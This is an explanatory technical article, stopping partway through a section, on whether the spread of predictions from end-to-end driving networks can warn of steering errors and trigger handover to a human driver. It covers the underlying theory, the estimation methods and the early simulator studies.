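# Predictive variance as a warning of errors in end-to-end driving models, and its use to hand control to a human driver

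## Driving models, predictive variance and the takeover switch

An end-to-end driving model is a neural network that maps sensor input, usually camera images, directly to steering, speed or a planned path. The older approach splits driving among separate programs that detect objects, predict where they will move, plan a path, and control the steering and brakes. An end-to-end model learns the whole mapping together, mostly by imitating recorded driving. In their basic form, these models give no sign of which of their answers are wrong. One proposed remedy is to measure predictive variance, which is the spread of the answers a model gives, or assigns probability to, for one input. A wide spread would serve as a warning of an error and trigger a handover to a human driver.

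The term "end-to-end" has broadened over the years. In their survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) note that in its narrowest sense it means direct regression from sensors to controls, whereas many current systems keep a good deal of internal structure, such as an overhead map of the scene. They still count these systems as end-to-end because training shapes all the parts around the final driving behaviour.

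### PilotNet and its successors

The usual reference point is PilotNet, a network from NVIDIA. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020) dates the original system to 2015–2016, and *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) described it under its earlier name, DAVE-2. The network takes one image from a front-facing camera and outputs 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres. The team used the reciprocal because a car driving straight has an infinite turning radius. Negative values mean left and positive values mean right.

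The network trained on about 72 hours of human driving. For each image it predicted a steering value, and training adjusted its weights to reduce the mean squared error between that value and the driver's. The network is small by current standards, with about 250,000 parameters. It learned useful road features from the steering signal alone, without labels for lane markings or road edges.

Recordings of good human driving contain few examples of how to return to the lane centre, because drivers rarely drift far from it. NVIDIA therefore added images from two side cameras, along with artificially shifted and rotated views, and paired each with the steering that would bring the car back in two seconds. The underlying problem is distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and those it encounters. According to Guan and colleagues, a model that strays from the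 expert's path enters situations that are rare in its training data, where it makes further errors, and these compound.

Bojarski and colleagues also had to count how often a human would need to step in. Their simulator recorded an intervention whenever the virtual car strayed more than a metre from the lane centre, and it charged six seconds for each one, to cover retaking control, re-centring the car and restarting the system:

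$$\text{autonomy} = \left(1 - \frac{\text{interventions} \times 6\ \text{s}}{\text{elapsed time in s}}\right) \times 100$$

If each human intervention is assumed to last six seconds, ten interventions in ten minutes mean the car steered itself 90% of the time. The six seconds were not measured from drivers. On a typical road drive in New Jersey, PilotNet steered the car about 98% of the time, excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another. At six seconds per intervention, that would mean roughly one intervention every five minutes. PilotNet output only steering, so the driver had to notice trouble unaided.

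Driving models from 2025 and 2026 mostly output paths. *DriveFine* (2026) contrasts early planners, which imitated a single expert path, with newer ones that use diffusion. Diffusion refines random noise into a path, so it can produce many different paths for the same scene. In *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), Wintel, Høeg and colleagues describe EnDfuser, which they built and tested in simulation. It produces 128 candidate paths from each frame of camera and laser-scanner data, each with eight points covering the next two seconds.

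### One answer, or a spread of answers

A plain network such as PilotNet always outputs the same number for the same image. Bojarski and colleagues fed it a picture of a forest with no road. The first layers produced mostly noise, which the team took as a sign that the network had detected no useful features in the image. But the final layer outputs a steering value for any image, and a value computed from noise has the same form as one computed from a clear view of a motorway.

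Networks that choose among classes (say, 200 narrow ranges of steering angle) give each class a score, and the scores add up to one. In *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, Michelmore, Kwiatkowska and Gal (2018) explain that these scores are a misleading measure of confidence because they come from a single pass with a single set of weights and can be very high for inputs far from anything in the training data.

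Predictive variance measures how widely a model's answers for the same image are spread. Suppose a model gives ten steering angles for an image of a gentle bend, all between 3 and 4 degrees left. For another image, its ten answers range from 12 degrees left to 9 degrees right. Both sets might average 3.5 degrees left, and a plain network would output roughly that average for both images, so only the spread would distinguish them. Researchers can get multiple answers through Monte Carlo dropout, in which they run one network many times with randomly chosen units switched off. They can also use a deep ensemble, in which they train several networks separately on the same task and compare the outputs.

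*What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) gives the standard account of two reasons a model's output can be uncertain. Model (epistemic) uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more data can reduce it. Michelmore and colleagues give the example of a model trained only on motorway images and then shown a dirt track. It will still return a steering angle, but its uncertainty should be high because its training data included nothing similar. Data (aleatoric) uncertainty comes from noise or real ambiguity in the scene. When low sun over-exposes the camera image and washes out the lane line, training on more such images would not restore the missing information, though a better sensor might capture it.

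The distinction matters for a warning system because Kendall and Gal found that inputs unlike the training data show up in model uncertainty but cannot be identified from data uncertainty alone. A car that tracked only data uncertainty could therefore drive onto the dirt track without a warning. False alarms are also possible. At a fork where left and right are both fine, a model without a route instruction may give widely scattered answers although none of them is wrong. Similarly, the spread of EnDfuser's 128 paths probably reflects the range of behaviour in the training data more than gaps in what the model has learned, because all the paths come from one set of trained weights started from different noise.

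### From the signal to the driver

A takeover switch is the rule that ends or limits automated driving when the uncertainty signal crosses a threshold. In full, the proposal is a chain:

1. The car's computer calculates the signal, ideally for every camera frame. PilotNet processed 30 frames a second, so a method that needs dozens of runs per frame multiplies the computing load.
2. It compares the signal with a threshold. A low threshold catches more errors and also flags more harmless moments.
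3. If the signal is over the threshold, the car warns the driver or slows down. EnDfuser has an optional rule of this kind with no human in it: when the variance of the planned speed passes the threshold, the rule sets the target speed to zero.
4. The car issues a takeover request, a prompt to the driver to assume control. The driver's assumption of control is the takeover, whether or not the car asked for it.
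5. If no driver takes over, the car carries out a fallback, such as slowing or stopping.

The takeover switch is useful only if the warning time is at least as long as the time a person needs to look up, understand the road and steer. The warning time runs from the moment the variance crosses its threshold to the failure. At 100 km/h a car covers about 28 metres every second, so if the warning is one second too short, the car travels that far after the failure before the driver steers. In a silent failure, the model makes a wrong prediction with low variance, so the threshold is never crossed and the driver gets no request to take over.

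The idea is nearly as old as PilotNet. In *Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, McAllister, Gal and colleagues (2017) argued that every component of a self-driving car should report its uncertainty. Part of their motivation was the first fatal crash of an assisted driving system, in May 2016, in which the perception software confused the white side of a trailer with bright sky. The paper mentions handing over to a human only briefly, as one example of how a car might explain its behaviour. In that example, an alarm sounds when the car cannot determine what to do, and the passenger has to take control. The main proposal was for the car itself to act on the uncertainty. In their worked example, the software misreads a vehicle that is about to turn across the car's path but passes its uncertainty to the planning stage, and the car avoids the crash. This example is hypothetical,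 as is Kendall and Gal's suggestion that a high uncertainty reading could have helped to avert the 2016 crash.

In *Safe end-to-end imitation learning for model predictive control*, Lee, Saigol and Theodorou (2018) named returning control to a human driver as one suitable response to high uncertainty. They built a switch with a learned threshold, but in their simulations it handed control to a conventional control algorithm, not a person. They described an earlier method, DropoutDAgger, as also returning control to an expert controller when the output variance is too high. *Spatial Uncertainty Sampling for End to End Control* (2018) treated reliable uncertainty estimates as a condition for the eventual adoption of fully autonomous vehicles. None of these early statements was based on a test with human drivers.

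### How researchers score a warning

In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 moments of driving are dangerous, and a signal flags 40 of the dangerous moments and 190 of the 950 safe ones. The true positive rate, also called recall, is the share of dangerous moments flagged, here 40 of 50, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of safe moments flagged, 190 of 950, or 20%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, 40 of 230, or about 17%.

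These figures all change with the threshold. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold, and the area under the curve (AUC) summarizes the signal's performance across all of them. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen dangerous moment has a higher signal than a randomly chosen safe one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 means the signal separates dangerous moments from safe ones perfectly.

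AUC does not depend on how rare danger is, which limits its use for judging a driving monitor. If only one moment in 10,000 is dangerous, a monitor that flags 80% of dangerous moments and 20% of safe ones will be correct in about one flag out of 2,500. Some authors use "false alarm rate" to mean the share of safe moments flagged, while others mean false flags per hour. If the signal updates once a second, a 20% share comes to around 720 flagged seconds in an hour of safe driving, which may be a few long episodes or hundreds of short ones. Michelmore and colleagues consider missed dangers the most important errors to minimise because they lead to crashes. That priority is reasonable if no one has to respond to the monitor, but a driver who gets a pointless request every few minutes may well stop responding.

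How a driving model is tested matters as much as its score. In open-loop testing, researchers replay recorded driving and compare the model's output with what the driver did. In closed-loop testing, the model's output moves the car, so its errors affect the situations it faces next. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) calls closed-loop testing the more faithful measure of driving quality, but says that safety limits it to simulation. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) classes the first version of the NAVSIM benchmark as essentially open-loop, because the model plans once from recorded data and the other cars do not react. It classes the Bench2Drive benchmark, which runs in the CARLA driving simulator with traffic that responds, as fully closed-loop.

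Results from open-loop tests do not always carry over to closed-loop tests. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) lists two planning models, UniAD and VAD. UniAD stays closer to the recorded paths, with an average error of 0.73 against VAD's 0.91, but VAD has the higher closed-loop driving score, 39.42 against 37.72. The difference in driving score is small, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if lower open-loop error meant safer driving. McAllister and colleagues had already objected that distance from a human's steering angle means little when the test leaves out where that human was going. So a study can show that variance rises with open-loop error without showing that it rises before crashes.

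### Who is supposed to be watching

A driver's role in a takeover depends on the level of automation, as defined in SAE J3016, the accepted standard from the engineering body SAE International. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the human must watch the road throughout and step in without being asked. An uncertainty warning is therefore an extra aid, and if it fails to appear, the driver should already be watching. At Level 3, the car does all the driving under set conditions, and the human may look away but must take over when the car requests it. That request is the driver's only cue, so if the system fails without issuing one, there may be nobody watching the road.

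### The four claims

The case for handing over control on high predictive variance combines four separate claims:

1. Spread goes with error: the model's answers scatter more when its answer is wrong.
2. The spread rises early enough before a failure to leave some warning time.
3. Acting on the signal prevents crashes, and does not cause new ones through needless braking or handovers.
4. A person can take over safely in the time that is left.

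Evidence that a signal predicts crashes does not show that it gives a driver enough warning. A signal that jumped half a second before every crash, and at no other time, would have an excellent AUC but be useless to a driver who needs several seconds to respond, though an automatic brake might still make some use of it.

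## Theory: why variance should rise with error, and when it does not

The claim that spread goes with error has a mathematical basis, though it is narrower than a warning system needs. Take a single camera image x. Good drivers who meet this scene steer at an angle y that scatters around an average f(x), with variance σ²(x). A trained network outputs an angle f̂(x), which depends on the drives in its training set and on random choices during training, such as the starting weights. Now imagine repeating the data collection and the training many times, and let f̄(x) be the average output over all the repeats. The expected squared error splits into three parts:

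$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-\hat f)^2\big] = \underbrace{\sigma^2}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{(\bar f - f)^2}_{\text{squared bias}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f-\bar f)^2\big]}_{\text{variance}}$$

Noise is the scatter among good drivers. Bias is the error that remains after averaging over all the repeats, so the networks share it. Variance is how far individual networks fall from their average, and it is the only part that disagreement between networks can reveal.

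Disagreement between the networks can still be a useful proxy for the whole error, because sparse training data can cause both. Where data are plentiful, the networks learn to match the recorded steering, so they agree and are close to right. Where data are sparse, each network extrapolates differently, so their outputs scatter and most of them are wrong. If all the networks extrapolate in the same way, their disagreement no longer indicates their error.

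Three invented frames, each with the steering angles of five networks, show what can happen. Negative angles mean left.

| Frame | Five outputs (degrees) | Mean | Variance | Right angle | Squared error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: ordinary road | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 | 2 | 0.004 | 2 | 0 |
| B: obstacle, passable on either side | −8, 9, −7, 8, 8 | 2 | 60.4 | about −8 or about 8 | 100 or 36 |
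| C: sharper bend than the networks detect | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 | 2 | 0.004 | 15 | 169 |

Frame C is a silent failure. Its error is the largest of the three, but its outputs are identical to those of frame A, so any threshold that flags C also flags A. In frame B, each of the five answers is sound, but their mean steers into the obstacle.

### What disagreement proves

An exact identity, the ambiguity decomposition, links disagreement to error for any set of M outputs. With m as their mean and y as the right answer, it reads:

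$$(m-y)^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}(f_i-y)^2 - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}(f_i-m)^2$$

The squared error of the networks' mean prediction equals their average squared error minus the spread of their predictions. *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) proves this by writing each network's error as the error of the mean plus the network's deviation from the mean. The cross terms cancel because the deviations add up to zero.

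The left side is a square and cannot be negative, so the networks' average squared error is at least as large as their spread. If frame B had a single correct steering angle, the five networks' root-mean-square error would be at least 7.8 degrees, whatever that angle was. When only one answer is correct, strong disagreement therefore proves that some of the networks are wrong.

Agreement among the models does not prove that their error is small, because the spread does not depend on the target y. *Bias-Variance Decompositions for Margin Losses* (2022) notes this in its account of the identity, which it credits to Krogh and Vedelsby (1995). In frame C the average squared error is 169.004 but the spread is 0.004, and the spread would be the same if the correct angle were 2 or 50.

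The spread enters the error of the mean with a minus sign, so for a given average error of the networks, more disagreement means a *more* accurate mean. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) finds the same minus sign for a wider family of error measures. If a car steered by the mean of five networks that scattered widely but evenly around the right angle, the steering command would be good, but the high variance would trigger a false alarm.

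### Data uncertainty and model uncertainty

Some networks output a noise level as well as an angle. With μ for the angle, σ² for the noise level and ω for the network's weights, the law of total variance splits the predictive variance in two:

$$\operatorname{Var}(y\mid x) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\omega}\big[\sigma^2_\omega(x)\big]}_{\text{data uncertainty}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_{\omega}\big[\mu_\omega(x)\big]}_{\text{model uncertainty}}$$

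*Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2017) applies this split to networks with uncertain weights. The data part is the average noise level across the sampled networks, and the model part is the variance of the steering angles they predict.

Neither part of the predictive variance measures bias. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) argue in *Position* that leaving bias out also distorts the estimates of both parts. A network that learns its own noise level can learn it only from the gap between its predictions and the recorded answers, which includes the network's systematic error as well as the noise. The learned variance therefore settles near the noise variance σ² plus the square of that systematic error.

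They demonstrated this with an ensemble of ten small networks on an artificial one-dimensional problem with a known answer. On the left of the input range, the true curve had almost no noise but oscillated quickly, and the networks failed to follow it. The ensemble's data uncertainty was large there despite the low noise, and its model uncertainty was small although the predictions were plainly wrong. Jiménez and colleagues found the same pattern in a real dataset, and they recommend treating model uncertainty estimates as lower bounds.

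Suppose the training data contained many bends like the one in frame C, and the networks steered at 2 degrees where drivers had steered at 15. Their learned noise level would then be near 169, and the *total* variance would trigger an alarm, but model uncertainty alone would not. A monitor that uses only model uncertainty, to avoid alarms in ambiguous scenes, therefore discards the only part of the variance that can reveal a bias. If the networks had not seen such a bend in training, however, nothing would have raised the learned noise level.

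*Can we trust our models?* (2026) responds to this argument as it applies to classification models. It proves that a model with calibrated model uncertainty cannot encode bias in its spread, but argues that such a model can still be trusted locally. For driving, the dispute depends on whether the calibration holds for the current camera frame. Calibration on familiar roads does not show that it holds on an unfamiliar one.

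### Monte Carlo dropout

Engineers use dropout, the random switching-off of units, in training so that a network does not rely too heavily on any of them, and they normally disable it afterwards. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on. With T passes of the same image, the mean and variance are:

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(x), \qquad \operatorname{Var}(y) \approx \frac{1}{\tau} + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(x)^2 - \hat\mu^2$$

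Bayesian inference assigns each possible setting of the weights a probability given the training data, and the spread of predictions across plausible settings is the model uncertainty. Exact inference is infeasible for a large network, but *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) showed that training with dropout approximates it. This justifies treating the randomly thinned networks as samples from the plausible settings.

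The term 1/τ represents noise. Gal and Ghahramani calculate τ from the share of units kept, the number of training examples, the strength of a penalty on large weights and an assumption about how quickly the function varies. None of these depends on the image, so 1/τ adds the same amount to every frame's variance. Michelmore and colleagues used τ = 0.00328 for their steering network, which makes 1/τ about 305. Adding 305 to the variances of frames A and B gives 305.004 and 365.4. The order of the frames and the AUC stay the same, and a threshold only has to move up by 305. But the ratio of B's variance to A's falls from 15,100 to 1.2, so anyone who monitors percentage rises should leave the constant out. *Functional Distribution Networks (FDN)* (2025) makes the general point that with a constant noise level, all variation between inputs comes from the model term.

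How well dropout detects inputs far from the training data depends on the network. Gal and Ghahramani trained networks on about 200 carbon dioxide measurements and asked for predictions far beyond the data. The predictions were not sensible with or without the extra dropout passes, but the passes did reveal high uncertainty. For a network with tanh units, whose outputs level off for large inputs, they plotted eight standard deviations to make the spread visible, compared with two for the other models. Michelmore and colleagues say that with certain units, such as the widely used ReLU, model uncertainty grows as inputs move away from the training data.

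Choi, Lee and colleagues report a less favourable result in *Uncertainty-Aware Learning from Demonstration Using Mixture Density Networks with Sampling-Free Variance Modeling*. They removed the training data from one quarter of an artificial input space and ran Kendall and Gal's combined method with 50 dropout passes. Neither its data uncertainty nor its model uncertainty identified the empty quarter well. Their networks used tanh units, which may be part of the reason. Whatever the activation function, the networks sampled by dropout all share one set of trained weights, so an error in those weights can persist in every pass.

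Dropout needs only one trained network, but it needs T passes per frame. Gal and Ghahramani point out that the passes can run at the same time, which keeps the delay constant if the hardware has enough capacity. Michelmore and colleagues ran 128 passes as one batch on a desktop computer and kept up with a simulator that sent about six frames a second, a fifth of PilotNet's frame rate. Amini, Schwarting and colleagues warn in *Variational Autoencoder for End-to-End Control of Autonomous Driving* that repeated passes are not always feasible in real time on many hardware platforms. A network trained without dropout also has to be retrained with dropout layers added.

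### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble replaces the thinned copies with N separately trained networks. Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the version they used for driving: the networks have the same design and the same training data, but different random starting weights and a different shuffle of the data. The combined prediction is an equal mixture of the N predictions,

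$$p(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} p_n(y\mid x,\omega_n),$$

and the variance of the N outputs is the uncertainty signal. In the original proposal, *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016), each network predicts a full probability distribution, so the ensemble provides a data term as well. An ensemble of plain steering networks provides only the model term.

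Networks that start from different weights can settle on quite different solutions, which thinned copies of one network cannot do. Grewal and colleagues state that ensembles account for multiple sources of uncertainty and, with many members, come close to full Bayesian inference. Jiménez and colleagues disagree. They argue that even an infinitely large ensemble trained on one dataset measures only the variance caused by random choices in training, and leaves out how the outputs would have changed if the engineers had recorded different drives.

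The algebra supports Jiménez and colleagues on this point. Let V be the variance of a single network over repeats of the whole process, including data collection, and let C be the covariance between two members of the same ensemble. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025) gives a decomposition by Ueda and Nakano (1996), in which the squared error of the ensemble's mean contains, besides noise and bias, the quantity

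$$\frac{1}{N}V + \frac{N-1}{N}C, \qquad \text{while the expected spread of the members is} \qquad \frac{N-1}{N}(V-C).$$

A higher covariance C raises the error and lowers the spread. For five networks with variance V = 10 and independent outputs, C is 0, the part of the error due to variance is 2, and the expected spread is 8. If C is 9 instead, that part of the error rises to 9.2 and the expected spread falls to 0.8. When the networks share a training set, C is exactly the part of the variance that comes from the choice of training data.

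Jiménez and colleagues measured the gap by drawing 20 artificial datasets and training ten networks on each. The variance across all these networks was larger than the variance within an ordinary ten-member ensemble. In their experiments, the ensemble's variance was also too low when each member was trained on a different resample of the data, although resampling should help.

An ensemble of N networks requires N rounds of training, N passes per frame and enough memory to hold all the networks at once, but no change to the design of the driving model.

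### Networks that output their own variance

A network can also learn to output a variance along with its angle. Nobody has to label the training images with the right uncertainty. Kendall and Gal obtain it from the loss, the quantity that training reduces. Assuming Gaussian noise, the loss for one image is:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{(y-\mu(x))^2}{2\,\sigma^2(x)} + \frac{1}{2}\log\sigma^2(x)$$

A larger σ² reduces the penalty for a wrong angle but increases the logarithm term in the loss. Suppose the network is 13 degrees off. If it outputs a variance of 1, the loss is 84.5. If it outputs 169, the squared error, the loss is about 3.1, the lowest possible for that error. Over many similar images, the loss is lowest when σ² equals their average squared error. Kendall and Gal train the network to output log σ², which avoids division by zero.

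This signal covers noise and, as frame C showed, any systematic error that was already visible in training. It needs only one pass, but it is unreliable on unfamiliar images because training never corrected the variance output for them. Kendall and Gal therefore combine it with dropout, which again requires repeated passes. They average σ² over the passes for the data part and add the variance of the angles for the model part.

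A single angle with a single variance also describes frame B badly, because the most probable angle would lie between the two gaps, where the obstacle is. A mixture density network outputs K possible angles μₖ, each with a weight πₖ and a variance σₖ². Its total variance is:

$$\operatorname{Var}(y\mid x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k\sigma_k^2 + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k(\mu_k-\bar\mu)^2, \qquad \bar\mu=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k\mu_k$$

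The left sum is the variance within the options, and the right sum is the variance between them. Choi and colleagues interpret the variance between options as model uncertainty. Their method needed only one pass, which took 48 milliseconds, compared with 1,209 milliseconds for the 50 dropout passes.

It is doubtful, though, that variance between options measures a network's lack of knowledge. One mixture network could describe frame B with a right-hand option of weight 0.6 at 8.33 degrees and a left-hand option of weight 0.4 at −7.5 degrees. About 60.2 of the total variance of 60.4 would then lie between the options, although the network would lack no knowledge of the scene. Choi and colleagues describe nearly the same case, in which a car blocks the lane ahead and both sides are open, and they expect it to produce high *data* uncertainty. But when they trained a network on two conflicting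 functions to imitate such a choice, the variance was low within options and high between them. Under their own labels, that means low data uncertainty, the opposite of what they expected.

Their tests suggest that the two sums together can distinguish missing data from a clean choice between two answers. Both sums were high when data were missing, but only the variance between options was high when there was a clean choice. This does not work under heavy noise, which raised the variance within options and left the variance between them high in some places and low in others.

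### The spread of sampled paths

In a diffusion planner such as EnDfuser, only the starting noise differs from one path to the next. Depeweg and colleagues used networks with a similar random input and counted the variation it caused as data uncertainty. By that definition, the spread of paths from one such planner contains no model uncertainty. Measuring model uncertainty would require comparing several planners with different weights, using either their average paths or their whole distributions of paths. Each path takes several refinement steps to generate, though a computer can process many paths in parallel.

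Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DriveMind*, measure the spread across interpretations of the scene instead. A vision-language model, which processes both images and text, keeps K written hypotheses about the scene, such as whether a pedestrian will cross, and gives each a weight w. The uncertainty is the entropy of the weights:

$$U = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\log w_k$$

Entropy is highest, at log K, when all K hypotheses have equal weight, and it is near zero when one hypothesis dominates. In one example, a car approaches an intersection with a cyclist near the crossing. Four hypotheses start with equal weights, which gives an entropy of 1.39. The system ends with weights of 0.78 on slowing down and 0.22 on stopping, which lowers the entropy to about 0.53. The remaining uncertainty is mild because both actions are cautious.

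Shi and colleagues say that the weights show relative support and are not calibrated probabilities. The entropy also covers only the hypotheses on the list. If the true interpretation is missing, the weight can still concentrate on one of the others, so the entropy falls even though the car's interpretation is wrong. The hypotheses also update only about twice a second, so a change in the scene can take half a second to reach the signal.

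### Mutual information

For models that choose among classes, mutual information is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. With p_t(c) as the probability that pass or network t gives to class c, and p̄(c) as the average over all T of them, it is:

$$I = -\sum_{c}\bar p(c)\log\bar p(c) + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{c}p_t(c)\log p_t(c)$$

Suppose five networks choose between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right, and each gives both sides a probability of 0.5. All five predictions are the same, so the averaged prediction has the same entropy as each individual one, 0.69, and the mutual information is zero. Now suppose three networks give the right a probability of 1 and the other two give the left a probability of 1. The averaged prediction has an entropy of 0.67 and the individual ones have an entropy of zero, so the mutual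 information is 0.67.

Michelmore and colleagues also used the variation ratio, a cruder measure that can confuse these cases. It is the share of passes whose top class differs from the most common one. If three of five passes give "right" a probability of 0.51 and the other two give "left" 0.51, the variation ratio is 0.4, the same as if every pass gave its top class a probability of 1. The mutual information in the first case is only about 0.0002.

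Depeweg and colleagues tested the separation on data with two equally likely branches, 10 sin x and 10 cos x, and few examples at high x. Mutual information rose where examples were scarce, and the data part rose and fell with the distance between the branches. They also used mutual information to choose which new examples to collect. This worked clearly better than choosing by total uncertainty on two of three artificial problems, and about equally well on this one. The networks were tiny, and the quality of the separation depended on the method for approximating the uncertainty in the weights.

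Mutual information excludes ambiguity only if each network represents the ambiguity in its own output. If the five networks in frame B are each certain, some of one side and the rest of the other, mutual information is high even though all five answers are sound. If all five are certain of the same wrong class in frame C, mutual information is zero. Computing it takes as many forward passes as the method that supplies the predictions.

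### When high variance is harmless and low variance is not

The alarm in frame B is false if the car follows one of the five answers, because any of them takes it safely past the obstacle. If the car follows their mean instead, it steers 2 degrees to the right and hits the obstacle, so the alarm is correct.

The training loss also affects whether frame B produces any spread. Suppose half the recorded drivers passed on the left at −8 degrees and half on the right at 8. The output with the lowest mean squared error is 0 degrees, which steers straight at the obstacle. Several well-trained networks like PilotNet would all learn roughly that answer, so the variance between them would be low despite the error. A network with its own variance output would at least learn a variance near 64 here. For the steering outputs themselves to scatter as in frame B, the model generally needs a way to represent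 separate options, such as classes, mixture components or sampled paths.

Adding passes or ensemble members of the same kind does not help detect a silent failure, because it only measures the same small spread more precisely. An alternative is to check the image instead of the prediction. Amini and colleagues train a driving network that also reconstructs its input, and they treat a poor reconstruction, weighted by the network's uncertainty, as a sign that the image is unlike the training data. This could catch frame C if the bend looks unfamiliar, but not if it looks like an ordinary road. Jiménez and colleagues mention a second model that predicts the first one's errors. They consider such methods robust to bias, but the second model must be trained and maintained, and it needs examples of failure to learn from.

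### Testable predictions

If the derivation is right, a variance signal should be reliable under certain conditions, and experiments can check each of them:

1. **Errors come from sparse data.** Variance should rank errors well in scenes that are rare in training, and poorly where the networks share a systematic error. Adding varied examples of the rare scenes should reduce both the error and the model uncertainty there.
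2. **Disagreement keeps pace with error.** As researchers gradually thicken fog or darken a scene, variance should rise along with the error. If the error grows while the variance stays flat, the networks are failing in the same way.
3. **Only one answer is right.** False alarms should cluster at forks and passable obstacles, and a route instruction that settles the choice should reduce them.
4. **The networks differ in relevant ways.** As an ensemble grows, the share of failures that it misses should level off above zero. Members trained on different drives should miss fewer failures than the same number trained on identical ones.
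5. **The failure develops gradually.** The formulas apply to one frame at a time and imply nothing about warning time. A car that drifts from its lane meets increasingly unfamiliar views, so variance has a reason to rise before it leaves the road. Before a sudden failure, such as a missed obstacle on a familiar road, there is no such reason, and the warning should be short or absent.

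## Simulator drives: does the signal rise before a crash?

Two studies had a network steer a simulated car and tested whether the signal rises before the car leaves the road. Neither let the car react to the signal, though a 2019 follow-up by the group behind the earlier study did. The two studies used the Udacity simulator, in which one car follows a looped track with no traffic, and small networks based on PilotNet that had learned only to stay on the road. Their results are now mostly of historical interest because current planners also have to deal with other road users, and variance has mostly done worse in the few tests on those planners.

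### Wrong angles on single frames

Michelmore and colleagues built two modified PilotNets in 2018. One outputs a steering angle, and its warning signal is the predictive variance over 128 dropout passes. The other chooses among 200 steering classes, each a quarter of a degree wide, and its 128 passes give mutual information and two cruder measures. Both networks used a dataset of 24,496 images, a fifth of which were held back for testing. The car travelled at about 15 mph (24 km/h) in both training and test drives.

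The network that outputs an angle averaged two crashes per lap, and the one that chooses a class averaged between zero and one. This made crashes easy to collect, but a signal that works on networks that drive this badly may not work on better ones.

Michelmore and colleagues first tested single frames. They picked 200 held-back images at random and drew the predicted steering angle on each as a straight line, about as long as three seconds of travel. They labelled the angle safe if the line ended on the road and unsafe otherwise. Variance separated unsafe from safe angles with an AUC of 0.64, which they call "only a slight improvement on random guessing". Mutual information reached 0.77 and, at the threshold they chose for it, flagged 81% of the unsafe angles and 28% of the safe ones.

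The promising result therefore came from mutual information, whereas a network that outputs a single angle, as the original PilotNet does, provides only a variance. There is no obvious theoretical reason for such a gap between the two signals, since both measure disagreement between dropout passes. The two networks also differed in their outputs, their accuracy and the frames on which they were wrong. Mutual information may be the better signal, or the second network's errors may have been easier to detect. Chance may also have contributed. If 50 of the 200 images were unsafe, each AUC would have a standard error of 0.04 to 0.05.

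The labels also add some noise. At 15 mph, a car travels about 20 metres in three seconds, and on a sharp bend a straight line of that length can end off the road even when the steering angle is right. Some "unsafe" labels may therefore mark bends rather than steering errors. Michelmore and colleagues briefly tried a curved line, but their reported criterion uses the straight one.

### The seconds before a crash

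For the second test, Michelmore and colleagues let the simulator run until the car crashed and then looked back at the recorded signal. They list the first five crashes, with the time at which mutual information first crossed its threshold and the time of its clearest peak:

| Crash | First crossing (seconds before crash) | Clearest peak (seconds before crash) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 5.2 |
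| 3 | 7.0 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 6.5 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 6.7 | 4.5 |

The first crossings may not be real warnings, because a signal with many false alarms would produce early crossings anyway. If it flagged 28% of safe seconds and the flags fell independently, 90% of seven-second stretches of safe driving would contain at least one flag (1 − 0.72⁷ ≈ 0.90). Real flags come in runs, which lowers that figure, but a crossing seven seconds before a crash is still weak evidence that the signal was responding to danger. The peaks are more likely to be related to the crash, but their timing varies from 1.2 to 5.2 seconds, and a monitor cannot identify a peak until the signal starts to fall.

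Michelmore and colleagues made a more informative comparison, between the signal at set times from one to six seconds before each crash and the signal at the same intervals before moments of normal driving. Mutual information best separated the two groups at three seconds. With a threshold of 0.501, it flagged 73% of the moments that preceded a crash and 28% of those that did not. The researchers chose the interval and the threshold after seeing the results, so the figures would probably be somewhat worse on new drives. They do not report these rates for variance.

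The low speed is another reason for caution. If the signal rises when something unfamiliar comes into view, the warning may come at a fixed distance from the crash rather than a fixed time before it. A car travels 20 metres in three seconds at 15 mph, but in about 0.7 seconds at 100 km/h. Michelmore and colleagues listed tests at higher speeds as future work. They suggest three seconds could be enough to take action, but did not test this with drivers.

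### 265 failures, four monitors

Grewal and colleagues ran a much larger test in 2024, with the car at up to 30 mph. They used 265 failures in which the car left the track. Some came from 21 laps in extreme conditions, such as snow at night, and others from 30 laps in milder rain, fog or snow. The rest came from networks with deliberately introduced training faults, called "mutants", driving in the same sunny weather as the training data.

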